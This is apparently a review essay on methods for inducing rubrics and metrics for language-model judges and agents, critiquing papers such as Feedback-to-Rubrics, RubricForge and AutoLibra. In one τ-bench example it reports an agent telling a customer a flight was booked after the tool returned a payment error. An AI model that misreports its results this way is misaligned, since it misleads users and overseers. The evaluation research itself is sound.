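A margin note such as "needs a citation" gives a reason and marks the passage that prompted it. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, use such notes on essays, research proposals and other documents to recover criteria that experts apply but have never written down. They assume that if a rubric captures an expert's criteria, a model given that rubric should be able to predict the expert's comments.

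A language model reads the expert comments in the training data and writes a first rubric. Each criterion includes examples and specifies when it applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, and where it ends and a neighbouring criterion begins. The model then receives a document, a marked passage and the rubric, predicts the expert's comment, and lists the criteria it used. A judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern as the real comment at the same level of detail.

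The model uses the mismatches to revise the rubric. If the expert wrote that a research question was too broad and the predicted comment was about grammar, the revision might add a criterion about scope or restrict the one about grammar. Each mismatch comes with the criteria that produced the wrong comment, which makes it easier to see what to change. After ten rounds, Yoshida and colleagues keep the version that best predicted the comments in a separate validation set and test it on documents not used to write or choose the rubric.

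| Method | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 |
| Retrieval: the model sees three similar past comments | 3.97 |
| Initial rubric | 4.66 |
| Revised rubric, without linking mismatches to criteria | 4.78 |
| Revised rubric, full method | 4.93 |

The initial rubric accounts for most of the improvement, and ten rounds of revision add about a quarter of a point. Pooled criteria did better than retrieved comments, which is useful evidence for metric induction in general because retrieval is the obvious alternative for a developer with a lot of old feedback.

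However, these averages depend heavily on artificial data. Only two of the nine tasks use comments that people wrote during ordinary reviewing. The full method raised the score on research proposals from 3.00 to 3.42, less than the variation between runs without a rubric, and the score on essays from 7.98 to 8.71. For the other seven tasks, Yoshida and colleagues used language models to generate documents and based the comments on existing rubrics. The average gain on those seven was about 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 on the other two. Comments based on a list of criteria are probably easier to turn back into a list than the remarks of a real reviewer, who may be inconsistent or object to something only once.

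The proposal rubric grew from five criteria to nine during revision. New criteria covered misplaced content, unclear wording, and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Another was for praise, such as praise for well-described limitations. All the comments in this task came from a single reviewer, so the rubric describes one person's standards. Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubrics with the originals on six of the artificial tasks. On those tasks, revision raised the rubrics' completeness by 1.2 points out of 10 and lowered their precision by 0.2 points.

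The method would be harder to apply to agents. Yoshida and colleagues give the model the passage that the expert marked, so it doesn't have to identify what deserves a comment. In a long trajectory, finding the step where the agent went wrong may take most of the effort. In the main experiments, the same model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both wrote the predicted comments and judged them, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the scores need checking against human judgement.

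### Evolving a rubric against known outcomes

Agent developers often have plenty of success labels during testing but none after release. For example, the only way to check whether a refund would work in a live shop might be to issue one. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricForge, a method that uses labelled trajectories to write a rubric for a judge that must later work without labels.

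The search starts from a competent general-purpose rubric in the style of G-Eval, a method for prompting judges. The judge uses it to pass or fail a few trajectories whose outcomes are known. A language model then uses the judge's mistakes and the correct labels to rewrite the rubric so that it describes visible signs of success or failure. GEPA, the optimiser from the AutoMetrics experiment, manages the search. Quinn and colleagues keep the rubric that produces verdicts matching the most outcomes in a validation set.

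For τ-bench, the final rubric has five criteria: the agent identifies the customer, finds and verifies the order, completes the request with the customer's confirmation, uses its tools without errors, and communicates clearly. The search compares whole rubrics, so a criterion can stay in the final rubric without contributing anything.

Quinn and colleagues care less about overall agreement than about one kind of mistake, which they measure with the false-pass rate:

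false-pass rate = failed trajectories that the judge passes ÷ all failed trajectories

Their reasoning is that a false pass can lead a developer to release a broken agent, while a false fail only costs another attempt. They tested the rubric on 62 trajectories, 52 of which had failed:

| | Generic rubric | RubricForge |
|---|---|---|
| Failed trajectories passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| False-pass rate | 0.173 | 0.115 |
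| Successful trajectories failed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall agreement | 72.6% | 77.4% |

The new rubric passes failures one third less often, although Quinn and colleagues say "roughly half as often". The two judges disagreed on only three trajectories, and RubricForge was right about all three. If each judge were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the same judge would be right in all three cases about a quarter of the time, so the gain in agreement is not statistically significant (p = 0.248).

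False fails are a bigger problem. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful attempts. A judge that failed every trajectory would have a false-pass rate of zero and agree with 84% of the labels, so the false-pass rate is informative only alongside the number of successes the judge rejects. False fails can also do more harm than Quinn and colleagues suggest. A developer who used this judge to select training examples would throw away most of the good ones. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which also served as the agent. A stronger judge might apply the rubric better, or might not need it.

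The three disagreements do show how a rubric based on outcomes can help. In one, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The generic judge accepted the agent's confident closing message. RubricForge's judge rejected the trajectory, but its explanation cited the criterion about identifying the customer, which has little to do with a payment error. Naming a criterion makes a verdict easier to inspect, but the named criterion may not be the real reason for the verdict.

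Quinn and colleagues also removed the criteria one at a time. Removing the criterion about completing the request raised false passes from six to seven, removing the one about tool errors lowered them to five, and removing any of the other three changed nothing. These differences are too small to rank the criteria, but they don't suggest that all five were needed.

A second test used WebShop, a simulated shop that gives partial credit based on how well a purchase matches the request. The induced rubric reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 out of 47. It ranked the attempts slightly better than the generic rubric, but its scores were further from the true ones.

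### What the signals can and cannot reveal

When the feedback consists of ratings, preferences or success labels, the language model has to supply the reasons behind it. The data can only rule out reasons that don't fit, and some will fit by accident. For example, if agents that greet customers by name also happen to book the right flights, a criterion about greetings will predict success just as well as one about bookings. Ryan and colleagues warn that criteria derived from many trajectories on only a few tasks may reflect quirks of those tasks, and they recommend that an expert review the list.

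Scores and labels also provide no information about behavior that doesn't vary across agents. If every agent in the sample asks for permission before spending money, a criterion about permission would give them all the same score, so it couldn't predict a rating, explain a choice, or separate successes from failures. The developer would have no metric for asking permission, and might not notice if the next version of the agent stopped doing it. Comments can reveal such a criterion because an observer can praise something that every agent does.

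Comments have the opposite weakness. They give reasons, but often don't indicate how much each one matters. A reviewer might leave ten notes about missing citations and one about a fatal flaw in the study's design. Yoshida and colleagues average their scores over comments, so a rubric that predicts the ten notes but misses the fatal flaw would still score well. A rating of the whole proposal would help show that the design flaw mattered more.

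Success labels don't depend on anyone's impression of the agent, as long as the check that produces them is sound. A customer who has just been told that a flight is booked may give the agent five stars even though the database contains no booking.

Combining the signals could address these weaknesses. A developer could take candidate criteria from comments and use ratings to weight them, so that the criteria would no longer depend on a language model's guesses about the reasons for the ratings. CoGym would be a good place to try this because its users left both comments and ratings, but Zhu and colleagues induced their metrics from the comments and Ryan and colleagues from the ratings.

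## Testing whether the metrics capture what people said

If a person complained that an agent forgot to sort by price, a judge with good metrics should find the same fault in the same attempt. Zhu and colleagues measure this with two numbers, coverage and redundancy. They use them to choose a set of metrics, then report the same numbers as evidence that the set is good.

### Matching traits to comments

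The judge, o3-mini at medium effort, scores a trajectory +1, -1 or N/A (not applicable) on every metric. A trait is a metric that received +1 or -1 for that trajectory. GPT-4o then matches each aspect from the human comment to the trait that fits best, or to none if no trait fits. Each aspect is positive or negative and can match only traits of the same sign.

An aspect can go unmatched because no metric deals with its subject, or because the judge scored the right metric differently from the human. Coverage therefore tests the metrics and the judge together. Over all the trajectories in a dataset,

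coverage = aspects with a matching trait ÷ all aspects

redundancy = traits that match no aspect ÷ all traits

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a web agent to find a recipe with chicken and quinoa and save it. The agent saves a slow-cooked chicken stew. The human feedback contains two aspects: the agent found a recipe efficiently, and the recipe lacked the requested ingredients. The judge finds four traits: the agent searched for the right thing, used the right buttons, should have chosen a different recipe, and chose one without quinoa. The last trait matches the complaint about ingredients, but the praise for efficiency matches no trait because the judge marked the efficiency metric N/A. Coverage is 50% because one of the two aspects has a match, and redundancy is 75% because three of the four traits have none.

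All three unmatched traits look like fair remarks. One of them, that the agent should have chosen a different recipe, nearly repeats the human's complaint, but it went unmatched because each aspect can be matched only once.

### Searching for the best set

The clustering model requires the number of metrics, N, as an input. Zhu and colleagues have it generate 20 sets, with N ranging from 4 to 13, and calculate coverage and redundancy for each. They keep the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best and choose the least redundant of these. For example, if three sets had coverage of 88%, 87.5% and 85%, they would discard the third and choose the less redundant of the first two. They then repeat the search with N within two of the chosen set's size until coverage and redundancy stabilize, usually within three rounds. More elaborate strategies, including genetic algorithms,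 did no better.

The one-point tolerance means the search could drop a metric for a complaint that only one person made. Eighty trajectories with an average of 1.5 aspects yield 120 aspects, so a single aspect is worth about 0.8 points of coverage. If only one person complained that the agent had bought something without permission, the search could switch to a set of metrics that doesn't cover this complaint, and the change would count as an improvement if redundancy fell.

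Coverage levelled off at between 6 and 10 metrics, depending on the dataset. The highest coverage was 88% on both WebArena and WebVoyager, and 60% on Sotopia. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower Sotopia figure to the variety of the tasks. The judge may also have contributed, since human reviewers agreed with it least often on Sotopia.

These figures come from the same comments that produced the metrics. On the 20 of 100 trajectories that were held out, coverage was less than 5% lower. This is a good sign, but the test was small. Those 20 trajectories contain perhaps 30 aspects, so the drop amounts to one or two aspects. With so few, chance alone could move a coverage of 88% by about 12 points in either direction. The held-out trajectories also came from the same agents and the same pool of annotators, and the test didn't measure whether the metrics work on new tasks.

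Removing the lists of good and bad behaviours lowered coverage by up to 30%, with the largest drop on CoGym. The lists probably help the judge understand what a metric means. If they helped mainly because they contain behaviours from the trajectories being scored, coverage should also have fallen sharply on held-out trajectories, but it didn't.

### Human checks on the judge and the matching

Language models also do the judging and the matching, so Zhu and colleagues had human experts review 40 random instances of each per dataset, as they did for the grounding, where 95% passed:

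| Share marked fully correct | CoGym | Sotopia | WebArena | WebVoyager | Baba-Is-AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Matching | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The averages are accurate to about four points, but with 40 instances a single cell could easily be off by ten. Matching did worst on the two web datasets, which also have the highest coverage. The true coverage is below 88% if GPT-4o's mistakes there were mostly false matches, and higher if they were mostly missed matches. The published approval rates don't separate the two. Errors can also accumulate over the three steps; if they were independent, all three steps would be correct in about 79% of cases (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90).

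No human checked the clustering directly, so the evidence for it comes partly from its coverage and redundancy scores. But Zhu and colleagues chose the clustering model because it did best on those two measures, so good scores partly reflect that choice.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns that chains of model evaluators can come to agree with one another while diverging from human judgement. AutoLibra is partly protected against this because its chain starts from human comments and experts checked samples from most of its steps. A developer applying the method to a new environment would need to repeat these checks, because approval rates vary between datasets.

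### Comparison with experts' categories

Researchers had already classified agents' failures by hand for CoGym and WebVoyager, and the designers of Sotopia had defined seven dimensions of social skill. Zhu and colleagues compare their metrics with these lists. The comparison for WebVoyager is the most informative:

| Experts' category | Induced metrics |
|---|---|
| Navigation stuck (44%) | *Access Barrier Handling* (2%), *Navigation Accuracy* (11%), *Step Efficiency & Action Redundancy* (13%), *Error Recovery & Adjustment* (15%) |
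| Hallucination (22%) | *Information & Verification Accuracy* (16%) |
| Prompt misalignment (9%) | *Result Relevance Accuracy* (9%) |
| Visual grounding issue (25%) | None |
| None | *Final Output and Summarization Quality* (18%), *Query and Search Strategy Efficiency* (7%) |

A developer who reads "navigation stuck" learns only that the agent got nowhere. The four induced metrics distinguish between failing to recover from an error, repeating useless steps, opening the wrong pages and stopping at an access barrier. This split is useful because each failure needs a different fix.

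The two sets of percentages are not fully comparable. The experts' four figures add up to 100%, so the experts appear to have given one reason for each failure. AutoLibra's figures measure how often a -1 rating occurs, and one trajectory can receive several.

The induced metrics miss visual grounding failures, in which the agent misreads what is on the screen. Zhu and colleagues say this is because AutoLibra observes only behaviour and can't interpret the model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that the agent and the annotators saw each page only as text, so there were no images for the agent to misread or for the annotators to check.

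On Sotopia, the method recovered the goal completion dimension almost exactly and split believability into three metrics, including one for whether a character's personality stays consistent. It also produced new metrics, such as one for negotiation tactics. Five of the experts' dimensions have no matching metric. Zhu and colleagues argue that three of these (knowledge, secrets, and financial and material benefits) often overlap with goal completion and believability. The other two, relationships and social rules, concern behaviour they describe as long-tailed, meaning it is rare. A character may break a social rule in only a few conversations, but that could be the most important thing about those conversations. A search that gives every aspect equal weight can be expected to miss dimensions like these.

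CoGym's nine metrics all fit under the experts' five categories, though some pairings are loose. Zhu and colleagues pair *Instruction Adherence & Follow-Through*, which agents failed 24% of the time, with "situational awareness", for which the experts reported a 40% failure rate. They describe the failure rates as roughly matching.

### Why redundancy is almost always high

Zhu and colleagues describe their metrics as having low redundancy, but their published figures are mostly above 50%. The following come from the two games in which they added metrics in several rounds:

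| Environment | Metrics so far | Coverage | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baba-Is-AI | 4 | 65% | 58% |
| | 7 | 83% | 59% |
| | 8 | 85% | 47% |
| | 9 | 92% | 59% |
| MiniHack | 6 | 83% | 61% |
| | 8 | 82% | 66% |
| | 9 | 88% | 71% |

Much of this follows from arithmetic. Each aspect matches at most one trait, so the number of matched traits can't exceed the number of aspects. If a trajectory has A aspects and T traits, with T larger than A, then

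redundancy ≥ 1 - A/T

A typical comment has one or two aspects. With 1.5 aspects and five traits per trajectory, redundancy is at least 1 - 1.5/5, or 70%, even if every metric is excellent and the judge makes no mistakes. When some aspects have no match, the minimum rises to 1 - coverage × A/T, where A and T are the numbers of aspects and traits per trajectory. For WebVoyager, Zhu and colleagues report an overall coverage of 82% and a redundancy of 75%. At that coverage, the same numbers of aspects and traits would give a minimum redundancy of 75.4%. The figure of five traits is only illustrative, but the example shows that 75% redundancy needn't mean the metrics are faulty.

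Redundancy therefore depends heavily on how much the annotators write. If they wrote twice as much about each attempt, redundancy would probably fall even with the same metrics. It's a reasonable way to compare two sets of metrics on the same comments, as the search does, but comparing it between datasets means little unless the comments are equally detailed.

The name "redundancy" is also misleading. Zhu and colleagues want to avoid metrics that overlap, but redundancy rises just as much when the judge correctly observes something nobody mentioned as when three metrics all penalise an agent for walking into the same wall. Correct observations that nobody mentioned seem to be common in WebVoyager, since most traits there match no comment, yet the experts approved all 40 of the judge's ratings that they reviewed.

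*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures that avoid this ambiguity. It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write pass-or-fail checks for a language model's outputs. People grade each output as good or bad. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they reject. In a test on product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks rejected 73% of the bad outputs and 39% of the good ones. A false failure is a real disagreement because a person graded the output as good, whereas an unmatched trait in AutoLibra may only mean that the annotator wrote about other things. Zhu and colleagues could get a comparable number by showing annotators the unmatched traits and asking whether each one is true.

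### Whether a vague metric could score well

The annotator of the climbing-gear attempt praised the search and complained about the sorting. If a developer had only two metrics, "makes progress towards the goal" and "avoids mistakes", the judge would probably give the attempt +1 on the first and -1 on the second. If GPT-4o accepted both matches, coverage would be 100% and redundancy zero. A more specific set of metrics might produce five traits, including one for the search and one for the sorting. Its coverage would also be 100%, but its redundancy would be 60%, so the selection rule would choose the vague pair, even though the developer would learn almost nothing from it.

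The initial search requires at least four metrics, which rules out this exact pair, but a few broad metrics could still beat many narrow ones. One broad trait can match several aspects of the same sign because GPT-4o looks for the best trait for each aspect separately.

The results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. If a few vague metrics could match everything, coverage would have peaked in the smallest sets, but it generally kept rising until there were at least six metrics. Coverage also fell when the metrics lost their concrete examples. Zhu and colleagues don't report a test with deliberately vague metrics, which would be a useful baseline. Another simple control would be to match each comment with the traits of a different trajectory. If coverage stayed high, the matches would be too generic to mean much.

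Coverage can be a poor guide to whether scores are right. *Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic methods for designing metrics, using a looser definition of coverage as the share of a fixed list of possible failures that at least one metric addresses. On a set of 58 answers to scientific questions, Ryan and colleagues' AutoMetrics and a rubric that a language model wrote for the whole dataset both covered 67% of the list. AutoMetrics' scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the independent quality labels, while the rubric's scores had a correlation of -0.12. AutoMetrics had the advantage of labelled examples to learn from, but the gap still shows that a rubric can address the right subjects and score them badly. AutoLibra's coverage is a stricter test because the judge has to agree with the human about whether the behaviour was good or bad.

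Even when the judge's sign matches the annotator's, the judge might not be following the metric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges follow their criteria on 1,000 health conversations, using a language model to reverse the meaning of each criterion while keeping the response the same. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in the other. If AutoLibra's judge behaved like this, it might give +1 on most metrics to any attempt that made a good impression, and many of those traits would match the annotator's praise. The drop in coverage without examples is some evidence against this, since a judge that ignored the text of the metrics wouldn't have been affected. Reversing the metrics and scoring the same trajectories again would be a more direct test.

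Coverage and redundancy don't measure whether a metric distinguishes one attempt from another. *RubricCraft* (2026), a paper on writing criteria for automatic graders, treats a criterion that doesn't as defective. Three of the MiniHack metrics, including *Boulder Manipulation Strategy*, gave every version of the agent a score of 0%. These scores may be accurate, because the agent may never have handled a boulder well, but they can't show which version is better. Such a metric may still be worth keeping, because it could become informative once the agent improves.

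### Criteria drift

Coverage is measured against the comments as a fixed standard, but people change their standards as they read. Shankar and colleagues observed this when nine industry practitioners used EvalGen to develop checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The practitioners graded outputs with a thumbs up or down while GPT-4 wrote candidate checks.

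Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. Participants added criteria, reinterpreted existing ones, and sometimes changed earlier grades, which the researchers call criteria drift. One participant who began by grading found rules that weren't in the model's instructions. Another, who hadn't started by grading, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand.

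Later evidence for criteria drift is thinner than the frequent citations suggest. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) comes closest to a replication. Its participants, domain experts and lay users, also refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and the experts became more likely to mention formatting and readability. The study raises the possibility that some of this is overfitting, in which people write criteria to suit the few outputs they have seen instead of discovering what they care about in general. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring text with language models, treats criteria drift as established and concludes that developers should derive criteria from examples. It adds that scoring also requires developers to compare groups of outputs to learn which criteria separate high scores from low ones. *RubricCraft* also cites the original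 finding without retesting it.

Criteria drift is an argument for AutoLibra's general approach, since its annotators don't have to state their criteria before they see what the agent does. New comments in each round also let them raise new concerns. But criteria drift weakens the coverage test. An annotator who first notices repeated clicks in the fortieth trajectory may have passed over them in the first 39. If the judge finds repeated clicks in those earlier trajectories, the traits count as redundant, although the annotator would now agree with them.

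The held-out comments wouldn't reveal this problem because Zhu and colleagues choose them at random. Early and late comments end up on both sides of the split, so the metrics are tested against the same mixture of standards that produced them. Holding back the last comments instead would show whether metrics based on the earlier ones still matched what the annotators cared about by the end. Asking the annotators to comment again on the first few trajectories would show how much of any difference came from changes in their standards rather than from the trajectories.

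## Whether induced metrics transfer to new tasks

The held-out comments in AutoLibra's coverage test were about new attempts by the same agents in the same environments. Zhu and colleagues claim more than that for their metrics, which they call "generalizable to different tasks". The phrase could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test:

| The metric stays valid for | A direct test | What Zhu and colleagues report |
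|---|---|---|
| New attempts by the same agent | Match the judge's ratings to comments held back from induction | Coverage fell by less than 5% |
| New tasks in the same environment | Collect comments on tasks that supplied none, and match those | The agent's success rate rose on unseen tasks |
| A new model | Collect comments on the new model's attempts, and match those | The improved instructions also helped a second model |
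| A new environment | Score attempts in one environment with metrics from another | They repeated the whole procedure in another game |

Only the evidence for new attempts tests the metrics directly. In Baba-Is-AI, the metrics came from comments on 6 of the 40 tasks. When the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its scores, the agent also improved on the other 34. The advice they drew from the metrics was therefore useful on unseen tasks, but this doesn't show that the judge scores those tasks accurately. For example, a researcher who learns that an agent keeps walking into walls can write a good instruction about walls even if the judge misjudges half the attempts on new maps.

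The evidence that the metrics transfer to a new model has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the player in Baba-Is-AI. Its success rate rose from 35% with the original instructions to 55% with the final ones, and from 38% to 58% on the held-out tasks. They conclude that the metrics are robust to a change of model, but they again measured task success. If Claude had a bad habit that GPT-4o lacked, no metric would cover it, and the success rate wouldn't reveal the gap. The later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers induced new metrics for it.

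The 2025 paper and its appendices do not directly test whether the metrics transfer to a new environment, although such a test would have taken little extra work. Zhu and colleagues could have scored their WebVoyager attempts with the WebArena metrics and matched the results to the comments they already had. If coverage had stayed near 88%, that would have been good evidence that a metric for web browsing works on websites that were not used to create it.

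The published lists contain some similar names. *Subtask Coordination* appears for both Baba-Is-AI and live websites, and the two games and the web all have a metric about navigation. Some qualities may matter in every environment. But the content under these names differs, so the similarity may only show that a language model chooses similar headings when given similar instructions. For example, one good behaviour listed for subtask coordination in Baba-Is-AI is moving towards the ball after removing an obstacle, which is little help to a judge grading an agent on a shopping site.

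### The MiniHack experiment

Zhu and colleagues present MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, as their test of generalisation to other domains. It has more kinds of action and more randomness than Baba-Is-AI. They chose four tasks for inducing metrics: pushing boulders onto fountains, finding a way through a dark maze, fighting giant rats in a corridor, and completing a quest that involved crossing lava. They then repeated the whole procedure from Baba-Is-AI, starting with new comments.

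The success rate was 0% at the start, 12.5% after one rewrite and 25% after the second. The main text reports three iterations, while the appendix describes two full iterations. The improvement of 15 percentage points reported in the main text is relative to a published baseline of 10%, not to the researchers' own starting agent.

The experiment used none of the Baba-Is-AI metrics. It shows that the method transfers, meaning that researchers can apply it to a new game and get metrics that help them there. But a developer who moves to a new environment should expect to collect new comments.

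Even within MiniHack, most of the metrics apply to only some of the tasks. *Target Navigation Effectiveness*, which concerns finding the stairs, covers every task except the boulder puzzle, and *Boulder Manipulation Strategy* covers only that puzzle. The metrics from later rounds each describe a single task. Zhu and colleagues say they expected this because the method is meant to produce fine-grained metrics. However, a fine-grained metric can still be useful on new tasks if it describes a behaviour that matters in many of them, such as "keeps track of which rooms it has already searched". A metric like "handles giant rats" is useful only for tasks that have giant rats.

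Transfer can also fail after induction, when people turn a general metric into specific advice. This caused one failure on the held-out tasks. The researchers had told the agent that in corridor tasks the goal always lies at the far east of the map. This was true of the task they had used to induce metrics, but in other corridor tasks the stairs may be to the west, and the instruction sent the agent the wrong way. The metric for finding the stairs would have applied equally well in either direction.

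### Too narrow and too broad

In one of AutoLibra's web tasks, the agent picked "iPhone 16 Pro" from a drop-down menu, and the annotator commented that it "did not choose iPhone 14/15". A language model could turn this comment into rules at three levels of generality. Suppose a judge applies each rule to two new attempts. In one, the user wants a hotel room for two adults, and the agent leaves the menu on one adult but reports the price correctly. In the other, the user wants the price of an iPhone 16 Pro, and the agent selects that model.

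| Rule | Hotel for two, menu left on one | iPhone 16 Pro, correctly selected |
|---|---|---|
| Choose iPhone 14 or 15 | Not applicable | -1, wrongly |
| Set menus and filters to the values that the task requires | -1, correctly | +1, correctly |
| Be accurate | +1 or -1, depending on what the judge notices | +1, perhaps for some other reason |

On the hotel task, the narrow rule is useless but harmless, and the developer will at least see that it hardly ever applies. On the phone task, it penalises an agent for doing what the user asked, which is worse because the developer can't tell from the rating alone that the rule was misapplied.

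The broad rule always applies, but two judges who both follow it faithfully could disagree about the hotel, because one might consider the price and the other the number of guests. A broad rule transfers easily only because the judge reinterprets it for each task. Its score in a new environment may therefore measure something quite different from the original complaint.

The middle rule works in both cases because it refers to the task. It keeps the part of the comment about operating a menu and replaces the phone models with whatever the new user wants. AutoLibra's clustering instructions are meant to produce metrics at this level of generality, and *Element Interaction Accuracy*, the metric that includes the phone comment, is mostly that general. *Map Search Efficiency* and *News and Financial Information Retrieval*, two metrics from later rounds on live websites, are much more specific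 to particular kinds of site.

### Feedback applied where it does not belong

A rule worded at the right level can still cause trouble if a model applies it in the wrong place. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this. It studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which has a limit any person would understand. It tested whether Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, respected the limits in 100 such pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4.

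One piece of feedback told the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. Stephan and colleagues tested each piece on three sorts of prompt:

- *In-scope*: the feedback applies, as in a request to write a basic queue class in Python.
- *Near-scope*: the prompt resembles those cases, but the feedback doesn't apply, as in a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
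- *Out-of-scope*: the prompt has nothing to do with the feedback, as in a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

The simplest way to use the feedback is to put it in the model's prompt with an instruction to apply it only where relevant. Stephan and colleagues compared this with several training methods, including their own, C3PO. In C3PO, GPT-4 first lists categories of prompts where the feedback might matter, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing dataset. The model answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

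These answers supply the training data. On in-scope prompts, the model learns to prefer the revised answer to the original. On all the other prompts, it learns to keep giving its original answer. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

L_DPO is the loss from direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, compared with the model before training. L_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating a given text, here the model's own original answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training resists change outside the scope of the feedback.

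The researchers compared each new answer with the original model's answer on a scale from -1 to 1, where 1 means the new answer follows the feedback much better. On in-scope prompts, a high average is good. On out-of-scope prompts, any change is unwanted, so they averaged the size of the change regardless of direction. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, but simple programs scored the answers for 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length.

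| Method | Wanted change, in scope | Unwanted change, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompted model changed its behaviour almost as much where the feedback didn't apply as where it did. C3PO reduced the unwanted change by 70% on these figures, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 30%. It also lost about a sixth of the wanted change. Preference training without the two terms for other prompts did badly on both measures, so those terms account for most of C3PO's advantage. Making the terms stricter, so that the model had to match the original's full probabilities for each word instead of just imitating its answers, made it follow the feedback much less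 on prompts where it applied.

The model in these experiments writes answers, while AutoLibra's judge rates trajectories, but both receive rules in a prompt and have to decide whether each one applies. Reasoning about relevance halved the feedback the model misapplied, but it also made the model ignore a good deal of feedback that did apply. This is worrying because a judge with the same weakness would answer "not applicable" too often. Today's judges are far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and probably draw these distinctions better, but AutoLibra's evaluation doesn't measure how well. A developer could test this with near-scope cases, by giving the judge attempts that resemble those a metric was made for but in which it shouldn't apply, and counting the ratings of +1 or -1.

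### Shared criteria or a new rubric for each query

Another way to avoid misapplied rules is to have a language model write a new rubric for each query. A request for an iPhone 14, for example, produces a criterion about the iPhone 14, which a judge uses only once. Researchers who favour this approach argue that shared criteria are too vague to catch what is wrong with a particular answer.

Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, go further and write criteria for each question-answer pair. They trained a model on about 43,000 rubrics written by GPT-5, each with a set of dimensions and a description of what scores from 0 to 5 mean for the answer being graded. They compared the model's rubrics with a fixed list of nine dimensions on 240 question-answer pairs, mostly about mathematics and reasoning. Two people rated both rubrics for each pair on a five-point scale, without being told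 which was which, and a senior rater settled disagreements.

| | Fixed list | Written for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: how well the rubric fits this question and answer | 3.33 | 3.97 |
| Coverage: whether it includes the important ways this answer could fail | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Average number of dimensions | 9.0 | 8.4 |

The difference in relevance is substantial, but that is to be expected when one rubric is written for a single answer and the other list for all of them. The raters could also have recognised the fixed list after a few pairs, since its nine dimensions never changed. The smaller difference in coverage is more informative. The generic list already included most of what the raters thought important, and the tailored rubrics added only 0.21 points. However, this list is not a fair substitute for induced metrics, because nobody derived it from feedback on these kinds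 of answers.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested how well criteria of different specificity help a judge tell good answers from bad ones, using HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote criteria. Qwen models scored answers with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria shared by many queries, or with the physicians' criteria for each query. The query-specific criteria worked best. The 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric, which is encouraging for metric induction because AutoLibra's metrics are about that specific. The five general criteria often led to ties because the judge found that both answers met them.

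However, the test's design favoured specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, while the bad ones came from a language model told to satisfy the rubrics of other, randomly chosen queries. These bad answers might be fluent, careful and complete but about the wrong things, which a criterion about the patient's symptoms can detect but one about communication quality can't. The general criteria might have done better if the bad answers had been badly written or overconfident.

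The larger difficulty with query-specific rubrics is that physicians aren't available to write one for every query, and models are poor substitutes. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) tested a judge on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 queries with human-written rubrics. The judge chose the answer people preferred 47.0% of the time without a rubric, 47.1% with rubrics that a model wrote from the query alone, and 75.1% with the human-written rubrics.

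### Reusing old criteria in new rubrics

Dhole and Agichtein, like Deng and colleagues, respond to this by giving the model examples of earlier human work. RubricRAG retrieves past queries similar to the new one (20 for HealthBench) and shows the model their rubrics before it writes its own. The rank correlation between the resulting scores and those from the physicians' rubrics was 0.426 with no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with similar ones. Part of the gain comes from seeing what a rubric looks like, but most of it comes from choosing relevant examples.

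One query came from a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria about urgency and danger signs. With retrieved examples, it added criteria about preparing for transport and managing complications while waiting for it, which were closer to what the physicians had written. It also wrote one criterion that rewarded recommending a transfer and another that penalised failing to recommend one, so an answer that omitted the transfer would lose marks twice. Dhole and Agichtein found this redundancy in many of the retrieval-based rubrics.

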